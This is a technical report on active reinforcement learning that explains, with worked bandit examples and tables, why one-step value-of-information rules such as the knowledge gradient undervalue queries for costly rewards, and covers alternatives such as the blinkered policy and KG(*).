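# Why one-step value-of-information rules misjudge when to query rewards

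## Paying to see a reward and valuing one query

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Normally the agent sees the reward of every action it takes. In active reinforcement learning, the agent still receives every reward but sees a reward only if it pays to see it.

Such an agent has to judge what a piece of information is worth before it has the information. Computing that value exactly requires planning through every later observation the agent might request, which is rarely feasible. The usual shortcut is to value the next observation as if it were the last. This takes little compute and is often accurate, but it can be badly wrong, because an observation that is worth nothing alone may be the start of a very valuable sequence.

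### The active reinforcement learning problem

The standard definition comes from Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they first presented at a workshop in 2016. At each step the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to observe the reward that follows. An observation, or query, costs a fixed amount c in the same units as reward, and the agent tries to maximize total reward minus total query cost. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write the agent's return as

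Return = Σ (rₜ − iₜc)

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and iₜ is 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it does not. The reward rₜ enters the sum either way. An agent that does something harmful without looking bears the full loss and simply never finds out.

To keep the problem manageable, Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent sees a reward as soon as it asks and can ask only about the action it has just taken. Most of the theory concerns a still simpler case, the multi-armed bandit. The agent has K actions, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. It picks one arm per round for a known number of rounds (the horizon).

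The fee is realistic wherever people or laboratories supply the rewards. In a clinical trial, the reward is a patient's outcome, and measuring it may require an expensive test. Schulze and Evans imagine a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 per additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. A standard bandit algorithm has no term for the £5,000, so it cannot determine whether the trial should continue. Training language models also involves this cost, because good human labels are expensive. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes buying those labels selectively during reinforcement learning.

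If the query fee c is tiny, the agent can query every time and use an ordinary learning algorithm. If c is huge compared with anything the agent could earn, it should never query and should act on its initial beliefs. Between these extremes, the problem is harder than an ordinary bandit, as measured by worst-case regret. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not having chosen the best arm from the beginning, and here it includes the query fees. Krueger and colleagues note that worst-case regret over n rounds grows like n to the power 2/3 in active bandits, against the square root of n in ordinary ones. Making the horizon a thousand times longer therefore raises worst-case regret about 100-fold instead of about 32-fold. Regret grows faster in active bandits because each test to tell two arms apart incurs the fee c, however close the arms are, while in an ordinary bandit testing a slightly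 worse arm loses only the slight difference in reward.

### What an observation is worth

The rest of this section uses a small example, with numbers calculated for this report rather than taken from the papers. One arm gives a reward of exactly 0.6 every round, and the agent knows this. A new arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Its probability of giving 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent considers these two probabilities equally likely.

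That probability distribution over the unknown rewards is the agent's belief. Under the starting belief, the new arm's average reward is 0.5, so an agent that must choose now takes the known arm, which averages 0.6. Suppose the agent instead pulls the new arm and pays to see the reward. If it sees a 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the arm is the good kind from 0.5 to 0.8. The arm's average rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the agent should switch to it. If it sees a 0, the average falls to 0.32 and the agent stays with the known arm. Both results are equally likely, so the expected value of the best available average after one look is (0.68 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.64, a gain of 0.04 per round.

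This increase is the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it. The idea comes from decision analysis, where Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the value of sample information in 1961 and Ronald Howard developed a general theory of information value in 1966. The value can never be negative, since the agent may always ignore what it sees. It is zero whenever no possible result would change the choice. For example, Krueger and colleagues observe that every chess game passes through the opening position exactly once, so learning the reward there cannot help anyone play better.

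If the agent knew which kind of arm it had, it would earn 0.8 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.7 on average. The gain of 0.1 per round is the value of perfect information, and no set of queries can be worth more. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the best policy's expected number of observations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one observation. With 20 rounds and a query cost of 0.5, perfect information is worth at most 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the best policy makes no more than four queries on average.

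### Four ways to value a query

Let n be the number of rounds left, including the current one. Let Gₘ be the expected rise in the best average reward after m observations of the same arm. In the example, G₁ is 0.04. Let d be the reward the agent gives up by pulling the arm it wants to test instead of the arm that currently looks best. Here d is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

| Calculation | Net gain from querying, compared with never querying | Example: n = 20, c = 0.5 |
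|---|---|---|
| Next-reward rule | −(c + d) | −0.60 |
| One-step rule | (n − 1)G₁ − (c + d) | +0.16 |
| Block of m queries | (n − m)Gₘ − m(c + d) | −0.19 for m = 2 |
| Bellman equation | value of the best plan over all later beliefs | +0.21 |

The next-reward rule counts only the reward of the current pull, so querying always scores c lower than making the same pull without seeing its reward, whatever the agent might learn. For the same reason, several standard learning algorithms never query unless they are modified.

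The one-step rule assumes that the agent queries once and then acts on the result for the rest of the horizon. Under this rule, the agent should query if (n − 1)G₁ exceeds c + d. In the example, 19 × 0.04 = 0.76 exceeds 0.60, so the agent should query.

The quantity G₁ has a standard name, the knowledge gradient. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, give a formula for it when both the beliefs and the noise follow a normal distribution:

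G₁ = σ̃ × f(ζ), where f(ζ) = ζΦ(ζ) + φ(ζ)

Here σ̃ is the standard deviation of the change that one observation will make to the arm's estimated average. Its square is the variance of the belief before the observation minus the variance after. The number ζ is minus the distance between this arm's estimate and the best other estimate, in units of σ̃. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The formula adds up the sizes of the possible ranking reversals, each weighted by its probability.

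Powell and Ryzhov work through an example with five choices whose estimated averages are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. The knowledge gradient is 0.75 for the choice at 28, 0.57 for the choice at 24 and 0.40 for the choice at 26. It is higher for the choice at 24 than for the one at 26 because the agent is less sure of the former (a standard deviation of 5 against 3), so one observation is more likely to raise its estimate above 28.

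Their table concerns a single final choice. For an agent that collects rewards as it goes, the horizon and the forgone reward also matter. With 100 rounds left, querying the choice at 24 brings in 99 × 0.573, or about 57 units, while the agent gives up c plus the 4 units forgone by not pulling the leader. With five rounds left, the query brings in only about 2.3 units, which is less than the forgone reward even if c is zero. Querying the leader forgoes no reward, so with five rounds left it is still worthwhile if c is below about 3.

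The third calculation values m queries made together. For normal noise, Powell and Ryzhov treat the m observations as one observation with m times the precision and use the same formula. They also describe a variant, KG(\*), that picks the block size with the highest average value per observation. Blocks matter because a later observation is sometimes worth more than the first. Frazier and Powell show in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that the returns to information do not always diminish, in which case the plot of value against m can be S-shaped.

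In the two-arm example, the gains from querying do diminish. Two queries raise the best average by 0.056, less than double the 0.04 from one. The block of two costs more than it gains because the agent commits to the second query in advance. After a first result of 0, a second query cannot bring the new arm above 0.6, but the agent still has to make it.

The Bellman equation removes that commitment. It comes from dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions by working backwards from the last one. Let V(n, b) be the highest expected net reward obtainable over n rounds from belief b, and let m(a, b) be the average reward of arm a under that belief. Then V(0, b) = 0 and V(n, b) is the largest, over all arms, of

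m(a, b) + V(n − 1, b) without a query, and
m(a, b) − c + E[V(n − 1, b′)] with a query,

where b′ is the belief after the agent sees the reward, and E averages over the rewards it might see. Schulze and Evans justify this step by treating an unqueried reward as a blank symbol that leaves the belief unchanged. Active reinforcement learning then becomes ordinary planning in which the agent's belief is part of the state. A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal: given the starting belief, none has a higher expected reward net of query costs.

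Solving the Bellman equation for the two-arm example gives a simple plan. The agent queries the new arm once and returns to the known arm for good if it sees a 0. If it sees a 1, it stays with the new arm and queries again, because a second query now adds 0.032 per round over 18 rounds, or 0.576, for a fee of 0.5 and no forgone reward. If the second query shows a 0, the evidence is even again, and one more query is still worthwhile with 18 rounds left. The plan gains 0.21 over never querying and makes 1.74 queries on average, well under the ceiling of four. The one-step rule valued the first query at only 0.16 because it left out the option to query again after a 1. It still chose correctly here, and at this fee an agent that recalculates the rule each round makes exactly the same queries as the Bellman plan.

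### Why the exact calculation is costly

For arms that pay 1 or 0, the agent can usually summarize its belief about each arm by counting the 1s and 0s it has seen. K arms require 2K counts, each of which can run up to n, so Krueger and colleagues put the number of possible beliefs on the order of n to the power 2K. The time to solve the Bellman equation grows at the same rate. With at most 100 queries, two arms give about 4.6 million combinations of counts, which a laptop can handle, but five arms give about 47 trillion. Problems in which actions also change the agent's situation are even larger.

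Krueger and colleagues point out that if the average rewards of a bandit's arms do not change over time, the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good. A round without a query leaves the agent with the same belief and fewer rounds left, so a query that was not worthwhile in one round cannot become worthwhile in the next. The agent therefore only has to decide when to stop, though the best stopping time is no easier to calculate. Each shortcut in the table is a way of guessing it.

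### Two meanings of "myopic"

Researchers call both kinds of shortcut myopic, or short-sighted, and this invites confusion. One kind of short-sightedness ignores later rewards. The other counts all the later rewards but ignores later observations. Hay and colleagues mean the latter: their myopic policy acts as if it could make at most one further observation. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, complain of both. Existing methods, they write, leave out future computations and also leave out the effect of a computation on actions beyond the immediate one. (MCTS is Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates possible futures. A simulation there has the same role as a query: it costs something and may change the choice.)

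The two errors respond differently to a longer horizon. If the two-arm example runs for 2,000 rounds instead of 20, the query's value under the next-reward rule is still −0.60, because the formula doesn't include the number of rounds left. Under the one-step rule, the value rises to 1,999 × 0.04 − 0.60, or about 79. Ignoring later rewards rules out every query that has a cost, while ignoring later observations only undervalues some of them.

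The one-step rule also errs only by undervaluing queries, at least while the arms' averages stay fixed. The agent could look once and then commit, so the best plan is worth at least as much as that one. If a query is worth making under the one-step rule, the Bayes-optimal policy makes one too. Hay and colleagues prove this for their own setting. They warn that the converse fails because it often takes more than one observation to change a decision, so the myopic policy tends to stop too early.

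*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives the two quantities separate names. The dynamic value of a computation is the reduction in expected loss from performing it and then using the remaining budget as well as possible. The myopic value is the reduction if the agent must decide immediately afterwards. Tuisov proves that the myopic value equals the knowledge gradient when the loss is the shortfall from the best available choice. In the two-arm example, if the agent has a budget of two looks and one final choice, the first look has a myopic value of 0.04 and a dynamic value of 0.056.

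Sezener and Dayan also use the term "dynamic value", but theirs assumes perfect information later on, whereas Tuisov's assumes only the best use of a finite budget. In Sezener and Dayan's example, one room has two closed boxes of money and another has five. You choose a room and then open a single box. The rooms are equally good if you must choose the box blindly, but the room with five is better if you may peek into all the boxes once you are inside. For amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, a blind pick averages 0.5 in either room, while the best of two boxes averages 0.67 and the best of five averages 0.83. Sezener and Dayan call the average for a blind pick the static value and the average with full peeking the dynamic value. Any limited amount of peeking gives a value somewhere between them.

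Tuisov's framework, like that of Hay and colleagues, covers problems in which observations matter only through a final decision. It explicitly excludes problems in which the agent earns rewards along the way. An active reinforcement learner earns such rewards, so its calculation has to include the number of rounds left and the reward given up on the test pull. Neither correction helps when the myopic value is exactly zero, since multiplying zero by the number of rounds left still gives zero. Tuisov notes that this value can be zero even for a computation that makes valuable later ones possible.

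## A yes-or-no reward that cannot change the choice on its own

A query can have a one-step value of exactly zero even in a simple problem with two arms and a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.7 every round. The other gives 1 with some fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. There are 1,000 rounds, and each query costs 5. The figures for this example and its variants were calculated for this report and do not come from the papers.

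Under that starting belief, the unknown arm's estimated average after s successes in m queries is (s + 1)/(m + 2). It begins at 1/2, and one query moves it to either 2/3 or 1/3. Both are below 0.7, so the agent returns to the known arm either way, and the query is worth exactly 0. The net gain under the one-step rule is 999 × 0 − (5 + 0.2) = −5.2, where 0.2 is the reward forgone on the test pull. If queries were free, the net gain would still be −0.2, and a horizon a thousand times longer would not change either figure. An agent that follows the rule therefore takes the known arm in all 1,000 rounds.

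That choice gives up a lot of reward. The unknown arm is better with probability 0.3, and when it is, its average reward is 0.85, which is 0.15 more than the other arm's. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 per round, or 45 units over the horizon.

### What several queries are worth

Before the agent has seen any results, every number of successes from 0 to m is equally likely. Two queries both succeed with probability 1/3, and the estimate then rises to 0.75, so the expected best average rises by 0.05/3 = 0.0167. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way. The last column multiplies this rise by the number of rounds that remain and subtracts 5.2 for each test pull.

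| Queries made together | Results that change the choice | Rise in best average per round | Net gain, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | −5.2 |
| 2 | 2 successes | 0.0167 | +6.2 |
| 3 | 3 successes | 0.0250 | +9.3 |
| 4 | 4 successes | 0.0267 | +5.8 |
| 5 | 4 or 5 successes | 0.0286 | +2.4 |
| Perfect information | – | 0.0450 | at most +45 |

The first query has value only because a second may follow it. A rule that evaluates queries in blocks, such as KG(\*), can therefore assign a block positive value even though the one-step value of the first query is zero.

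Querying the unknown arm until the first failure or until four straight successes is better than querying any fixed block. The chance of k straight successes is 1/(k + 1), so the agent makes the second, third and fourth queries with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. That comes to 2.08 queries on average, or 10.4 units in fees. All four queries show successes with probability 1/5. The estimate is then 5/6, and the agent stays with the unknown arm for the remaining 996 rounds, which adds 0.2 × 0.1333 × 996 = 26.6 units on average. The test pulls earn 0.2 less in total, on average, than the known arm would have. The plan therefore nets about 16 units, compared with zero for the one-step rule.

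Solving the Bellman equation for the same example gives a maximum of 17.3 units, so this simple plan achieves over 90% of that. The rest comes from continuing to query after some failures. For example, after three successes and then a failure, the estimate is 2/3, below the known arm's 0.7, but further querying is still worth 17.6 units.

### When a single result can't matter

*On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) states exactly when the knowledge gradient, the one-step value of a query, is zero. For an arm that is not in the lead, it is zero when even the highest possible reward would not raise the arm's estimate above the leader's. For the leading arm, it is zero when even the lowest possible reward would not lower the arm's estimate below the runner-up's.

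A single reward of 1 or 0 can change an estimate by only a limited amount. In the example, the best possible result raises the unknown arm's estimate to 2/3, so a query has zero value if the known arm's mean reward is 2/3 or more. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a sufficiently extreme observation could always reverse the ranking. The knowledge gradient is then never exactly zero, though it may be tiny.

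The zeros can also make the agent choose the wrong arm. Edwards and colleagues study ordinary bandits, in which the agent sees every reward. Suppose that one arm has failed once, which puts its estimate at 1/3, and another has failed twice, which puts it at 1/4. The first arm has the higher estimate and the agent knows less about it, which are both reasons to pull it. But its knowledge gradient is zero, because one more failure would only lower its estimate to 1/4, a tie with the second arm. A success on the second arm would raise that arm's estimate to 2/5, above the first arm's 1/3. The second arm's knowledge gradient is therefore 1/60, and with more than six rounds left the one-step rule selects it. Edwards and colleagues call such choices dominated and show that the optimal policy for an infinite horizon never makes them. In their simulations with low success rates, the rule did worse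 than always pulling the arm with the highest estimate.

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) describe a case with higher stakes, in which an emergency manager must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. The manager loses 1 unit by evacuating and 20 by failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit. The manager can run weather simulations, each predicting either serious damage or none. Callaway and colleagues remark that one simulation may not make it safe to skip the evacuation, but two or more could.

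Under the starting belief, the chance of serious damage is 0.1, so staying has an expected cost of 20 × 0.1 = 2, and the manager evacuates at a cost of 1. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 0.05 and the expected cost of staying to 1, the same as the cost of evacuating, so it saves nothing. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 0.033 and the expected cost of staying to 0.67. Both simulations are reassuring with probability 0.855, so the pair saves 0.285 units on average, although the one-step value of the first is zero.

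### A rule that starts and then quits

If the known arm yields 0.6 instead of 0.7, one success is enough to change the choice. The first query raises the best average by 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.6) = 0.033 per round, for a net gain of 28.2 units, so querying is worthwhile under the one-step rule.

If the result is a failure, the estimate falls to 1/3. One success after that would raise it only to 1/2, still below the known arm's value, so the one-step value of another query is zero and the agent returns to the known arm permanently. Yet the unknown arm is still the better one with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and perfect information would still be worth about 21 units.

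At a fee of 5, quitting after a first failure loses only about 0.1 units compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, which queries once more. But the one-step rule quits there whatever the fee. At a fee of 1, an agent that kept querying after the failure until it saw either another failure or four straight successes would gain 5.7 units on average.

With the fee at 5, the larger losses come after a success:

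- **A success and then a failure.** The estimate is back at 1/2, and one more success would only tie it with the known arm at 0.6. The agent quits, although further querying is worth 16.1 units.
- **Two straight successes.** The estimate is 0.75, and one failure would only bring it down to 0.6, again a tie. The agent commits to the unknown arm without checking further, which costs 5.6 units on average.

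The one-step rule nets 42.3 units here, compared with 46.9 for the Bayes-optimal policy. It captures about 90% of the available gain when the known arm yields 0.6, but none when that arm yields 0.7. With a fee of 5, the rule switches from querying to never querying when the known arm yields about 0.656.

### Twenty-five unknown arms

Hay and colleagues tested the one-step rule on a problem with 25 yes-or-no arms. The agent could sample the arms at a cost of c per sample before making one final choice. Over 1,000 trials, they measured regret as the shortfall from the best arm plus the cost of sampling. The rule's performance leveled off as c fell, because the agent quickly reached a point where no single sample could change its final choice.

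Every arm starts with an estimate of 1/2, and the policy samples untried arms until one succeeds and its estimate rises to 2/3. After that, a success on another untried arm would only tie with the leader, and a failure on the leader would only bring it level with the untried arms, so every possible sample has a one-step value of zero. At any sampling cost below 1/12, the policy therefore almost always stops at its first success, after two samples on average. The arm it picks succeeds two-thirds of the time on average, while the best of 25 such arms succeeds 96% of the time.

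The rule remains in use despite these failures. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, review methods by which a robot decides whether to keep planning or to act. They know of only one earlier practical method that does this during a task with uncertain outcomes, and it values a single further planning step at a time. They call this the most significant of the assumptions that limit the method's performance. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) uses the one-step rule as a benchmark for a person inspecting search results, because the rule's stopping threshold has a simple formula. The paper proves that this threshold is never above the optimal one, so a user who follows the rule never inspects for longer than is optimal.

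### How many queries the best policy makes

Hay and colleagues give an upper bound on how many queries an agent should make on average. With the known arm at 0.7, the bound is 45/5 = 9. It holds because a policy that spent more on fees than perfect information is worth would do worse than never querying. The Bayes-optimal policy makes only 2.4 queries on average, because most runs end with an early failure.

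The bound applies to the average, and a single run can be much longer. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the known arm yields 1/2 and the unknown arm's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favor of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. For a suitable sampling cost, the best policy continues while that difference is −1, 0 or 1. If the difference is 0, it will be 0 again after two more samples with probability 4/9. A run can therefore last any length of time, and an optimal agent's total sampling cost may exceed the value of the decision.

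When every success rate is equally likely at the start, each sample moves the estimate less than the one before. For this case, Hay and colleagues prove that with one known arm paying λ and one final choice, the best policy makes at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 observations. They find the point beyond which even the most favorable single observation is worth less than c, which implies that the best policy has stopped by then. A fee of 5 spread over 1,000 rounds corresponds to a cost of 0.005 on one final choice, which gives a limit of 39 observations for λ = 0.7. In the 1,000-round example, the Bayes-optimal policy never makes more than 13.

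### The blinkered policy

Because the number of queries is limited, an agent can solve the problem with one unknown arm exactly. The blinkered policy of Hay and colleagues uses this to approximate problems with many unknown arms. It considers any number of future queries, but only about one arm at a time, as if it wore blinkers. It works as follows:

1. Pick an unknown arm and replace all the others with a single known arm, which pays the highest of their current estimates.
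2. Solve this smaller problem by working backwards from the longest possible run of queries. At each combination of successes and failures, compare the value of stopping with the value of one more query followed by the best continuation.
3. Repeat this for every arm, and find the arm with the highest value of querying.
4. If that value exceeds the value of stopping, query that arm once, update the belief and start again from step 1. Otherwise stop and take the arm with the best estimate.

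Step 2 is the same backward induction that Tuisov uses to characterize the best policy in general. It is practical here because it tracks the successes and failures of one arm at a time instead of all the arms together. The agent solves K small problems instead of one whose size grows exponentially with K. Each small problem involves at most about 1/(4c) observations, so the computing time grows with the square of 1/c.

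The table below gives the results of the backward calculation for the example with the known arm at 0.7. Each value is the reward above what the agent would earn by taking the known arm in every remaining round.

| Results so far | Estimate | Value of stopping | Value of querying | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 17.3 | Query |
| 1 success | 0.67 | 0 | 45.0 | Query |
| 2 successes | 0.75 | 49.9 | 75.1 | Query |
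| 3 successes | 0.80 | 99.7 | 104.9 | Query |
| 4 successes | 0.83 | 132.8 | 131.1 | Keep the unknown arm |
| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0 | −5.4 | Return to the known arm |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0 | −2.5 | Return to the known arm |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 0.60 | 0 | 5.5 | Query |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | 0.67 | 0 | 17.6 | Query |

The row for three successes shows how the calculation works. If the agent stops querying, it stays with the unknown arm for 997 rounds and gains 0.1 in each, or 99.7 units. If it queries again, it loses 5 units to the query and gains 0.1 on the pull. It then sees a fourth success with probability 0.8, a position worth 132.8, or a failure with probability 0.2, worth 17.6. The total is −4.9 + 106.2 + 3.5, or about 104.9. This is more than the 99.7 from stopping, so a fourth query is worthwhile.

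With one unknown arm, this procedure is exactly optimal. Its only approximation is in step 1, which treats the other arms as if the agent could learn nothing more about them. That is true when the only other arm is known, so the small problem is the same as the full problem. Once the agent goes back to the known arm, it stays there. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) establishes the corresponding result for ordinary bandits with one known arm: under standard forms of discounting, once the known arm is the best choice, it remains so.

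With several unknown arms, the blinkered policy is no longer exact, because it ignores the option of testing one arm and then another. The value it assigns to a query still lies between the one-step value and the true value. In the 25-arm experiment, the policy had significantly lower regret than every other policy Hay and colleagues tried. Callaway and colleagues later compared it with the exact solution on problems with two to five yes-or-no arms and at most 24 samples. Averaged over a range of sampling costs, the optimal policy earned 0.660, the blinkered policy 0.656 and the one-step rule 0.60. A policy that always used every sample earned only 0.20, so sampling as much as possible does not fix the problem of stopping too early.

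*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2009) describes an earlier version of the idea that takes less computation. The method values fixed batches of measurements of one item, picks the batch with the highest net value, makes a single measurement from it and then recalculates. Carrying out the whole batch performed poorly. On simulated problems with one known and one unknown item, the method reduced regret by 0.15 on average compared with the one-step rule, where the largest possible difference was 0.5. With five unknown items, searching every possible set of measurements was only marginally better, despite taking exponentially more computation.

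An agent that considers only fixed batches of queries can still stop too early. In the example with the known arm at 0.7, no batch of any size is worth its fees after two successes and a failure. Yet querying is worth 5.5 units to an agent that can stop as soon as the results turn bad. Hay and colleagues' version includes the value of being able to stop at that point, but Tolpin and Shimony's does not.

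Both versions assume that measuring one arm reveals nothing about the others. Tolpin and Shimony also simulated items whose values were linked. As the links grew stronger, a scheme that estimated the value of measuring several different items together overtook the blinkered scheme.

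## Noisy numerical rewards whose value follows an S-curve

A single query about a yes-or-no reward can be worth exactly zero. When a numerical reward has normally distributed noise, a single query is always worth more than zero, but its value can be so small that the one-step rule rejects the query even when a series of queries would be worthwhile.

Suppose a known arm gives 0.5 every round. The agent's belief about a second arm's average reward is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Individual rewards from that arm vary around its average with a standard deviation of 5. Each query subtracts 2 from the agent's total reward, and testing the second arm instead of pulling the known one loses another 0.5 in expected reward. The results for this example and its variants are original calculations, not findings from the papers.

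The noise has 25 times the variance of the belief, so after one query the agent should move its estimate only 1/26 of the way toward the reward it saw. Raising the estimate from 0 to 0.5 would take a reward of at least 13, which has about a 1 in 185 chance of occurring. After ten queries, the estimate moves 10/35 of the way toward the average reward, so an average of at least 1.75 is enough. The chance of that is better than 1 in 6.

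### The value of a block of queries

Let s be the standard deviation, judged in advance, of the agent's estimate after m queries. Its square is the variance of the belief before the queries minus the variance after them:

s² = 1 − 1/(1 + m/25) = m/(m + 25)

Seen from the start, the later estimate is s times a standard normal variable Z. The agent will switch arms only if sZ exceeds the gap of 0.5, and it then gains the difference. The average gain per round, v(m), is the same quantity as Gₘ in the earlier two-arm example:

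v(m) = E[max(0, sZ − gap)] = s × f(−gap/s), where f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

With m = 1 this is the ordinary knowledge gradient. A block of m queries is worthwhile if (n − m)v(m) exceeds 2.5m, which gives the last column of the table.

| Queries in the block | Chance of switching | v(m) | v(m) per query | Rounds needed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.00034 | 0.0003 | 7,420 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.0035 | 0.0018 | 1,420 |
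| 5 | 11% | 0.022 | 0.0044 | 580 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 510 |
| 25 | 24% | 0.100 | 0.0040 | 650 |
| 50 | 27% | 0.135 | 0.0027 | 980 |
| Perfect information | 31% | 0.198 | – | – |

Ten queries are worth about 150 times as much as one. With between roughly 510 and 7,400 rounds, a block of ten has a positive net gain, but an agent using the one-step rule never queries. With 5,000 rounds, for example, the first query has a one-step net gain of −0.8, so the agent takes the known arm in every round. A block of ten would gain about 226 units, and the best fixed block, of around 70 queries, would gain about 560.

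With a longer horizon of 8,000 rounds, the first query just passes the one-step test, but the agent stops after that query 53% of the time. That observation slightly narrows the agent's belief, so a second one would move the estimate less than the first could. Even if the first query returns exactly the reward the agent expected, the second fails the test, although perfect information would still be worth about 1,500 units.

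### When the curve is S-shaped

As m grows, v(m) is nearly flat at first, then steepens, then levels off. The first query adds 0.00034, the fifth adds 0.0065, and each one after that adds a little less. Economists have known since Radner and Stiglitz (1984) that returns to information need not diminish, as Whitmeyer recounts in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024).

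The S-curve comes from two opposing effects. The spread s grows fastest at the beginning, which on its own would give diminishing returns. But v rises with s at the rate φ(gap/s), which is tiny while s is small compared with the gap. The rate is 0.015 after one query and 0.26 after ten. Early queries widen the spread of possible estimates, but almost none of those estimates would change the choice.

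The S-curve requires both noisy rewards and a gap between the two arms. Powell, in *The Knowledge Gradient*, a web page summarizing research on the method, attributes it to very noisy experiments. But if the arms start level, φ(gap/s) is constant at 0.40 and returns diminish from the first query, however noisy the rewards are. With noise of 5 and no gap, one query is worth 0.078, about 230 times its value with a gap of 0.5. Returns also diminish from the first query if the gap stays at 0.5 but the noise falls to 1, because one query then provides as much information as 25 did at noise 5. The first query is worth 0.100, the next adds only 0.035, and an agent following the one-step rule would query with as few as 27 rounds left.

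Powell and Ryzhov plot two cases with a gap of 5 and a belief whose standard deviation is 1.5. With noise of 2.5, they find an S-curve. By the formula above, one observation is worth about 5 trillionths of a unit in this case, and fifty are worth about 0.0001. With noise of 1, they describe the curve as concave, meaning that each observation adds less than the one before. But the gains shrink only after the second observation, and two observations are worth more than four times as much as one. Their plot hides the small first gain because it begins at one observation.

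They also state, too strongly, that the S-curve always arises when an experiment has only two outcomes, such as success and failure. In the earlier two-arm example the rewards were 1 or 0, yet two queries were worth less than twice as much as one. Whether the S-curve arises depends on whether one result can change the choice, and in that example a single success could.

Reyes and Powell (2020), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, suggest checking the one-step value by comparing the value of running an experiment once with the value of running it twice. In the example with noise of 5, two queries are worth about ten times as much as one, so the one-step value is a poor guide.

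### Many identical arms

The S-curve also affects how an agent should divide a fixed number of queries among several arms. Frazier and Powell show that when many arms look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them than to measure them all equally. They present this as a paradox, since the agent has no reason to think the arms it ignores are worse.

Suppose there are 50 arms, each like the unknown arm above, and the agent has 50 queries to make before one final choice. If it tests some of the arms equally often and then takes the arm with the best estimate, the chosen arm's expected average reward is as follows:

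| Arms tested | Queries per arm | Expected average of the chosen arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.33 |

Testing every arm once gives the agent the most candidates, but the highest score is mostly due to luck. Testing only one or two arms gives accurate estimates of too few candidates. The best compromise is to query about seven randomly chosen arms about seven times each.

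Powell and Ryzhov reproduce a similar calculation from Frazier and Powell, also with a budget of 50. When the noise level is 1/2, the best plan is to observe all 50 alternatives once. When it is 16, the best plan is to pick eight arbitrarily and ignore the other 42. The formula also gives eight if the noise level is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the belief. That ratio is 25 in the example here. Powell and Ryzhov suggest that the same effect helps explain why people favor familiar brands and why companies keep to established vendors. Using a crude filter to narrow the candidates to a few may be better than testing all of them lightly.

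Frazier and Powell also prove that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that once each alternative has had enough measurements, further measurements bring diminishing returns. In the two-arm example, diminishing returns begin at about the fifth query. The one-step rule is therefore most misleading at the start, when the agent is deciding whether to investigate an arm at all.

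### Averaging over a block with KG(\*)

Frazier and Powell's KG(\*) rule addresses this by scoring each arm by its highest v(m)/m. In the example, the best block size is 10 queries, which average 0.0050 each, 15 times the one-step value of the first query. When returns diminish from the start, the best block size is 1 and KG(\*) is the same as the ordinary knowledge gradient. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide to this group's papers, reports that the ordinary rule can learn poorly when value follows an S-curve and that KG(\*) does well when the effect is large.

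KG(\*) assumes that the agent has enough queries left for the whole block, as Powell and Ryzhov point out. An agent with three queries left gains nothing from knowing that ten would be worthwhile. This is common in laboratories. Reyes and Powell describe a drug-discovery problem with some 100,000 candidate molecules and enough money to test 40 or 50. As an alternative, Powell and Ryzhov propose calculating the knowledge gradient as if one observation had θ times its real precision, and choosing θ by simulation. The best θ then reflects the budget, but the agent's designer has to run those simulations for each new kind of problem.

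The ratio v(m)/m also leaves out the fee and the horizon, because it was designed for allocating a fixed budget. In active reinforcement learning, the agent has to compare (n − m)v(m) with m(c + d), where d is the reward given up on each test pull. The two criteria can lead to very different block sizes. With 5,000 rounds left, v(m)/m is still highest at m = 10, while the net gain is highest at around 70. The agent can use the smaller number to decide whether to start querying, but not when to stop.

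In both calculations, the agent also commits to the whole block. Without that commitment, querying becomes worthwhile at a shorter horizon than the 510 rounds in the table.

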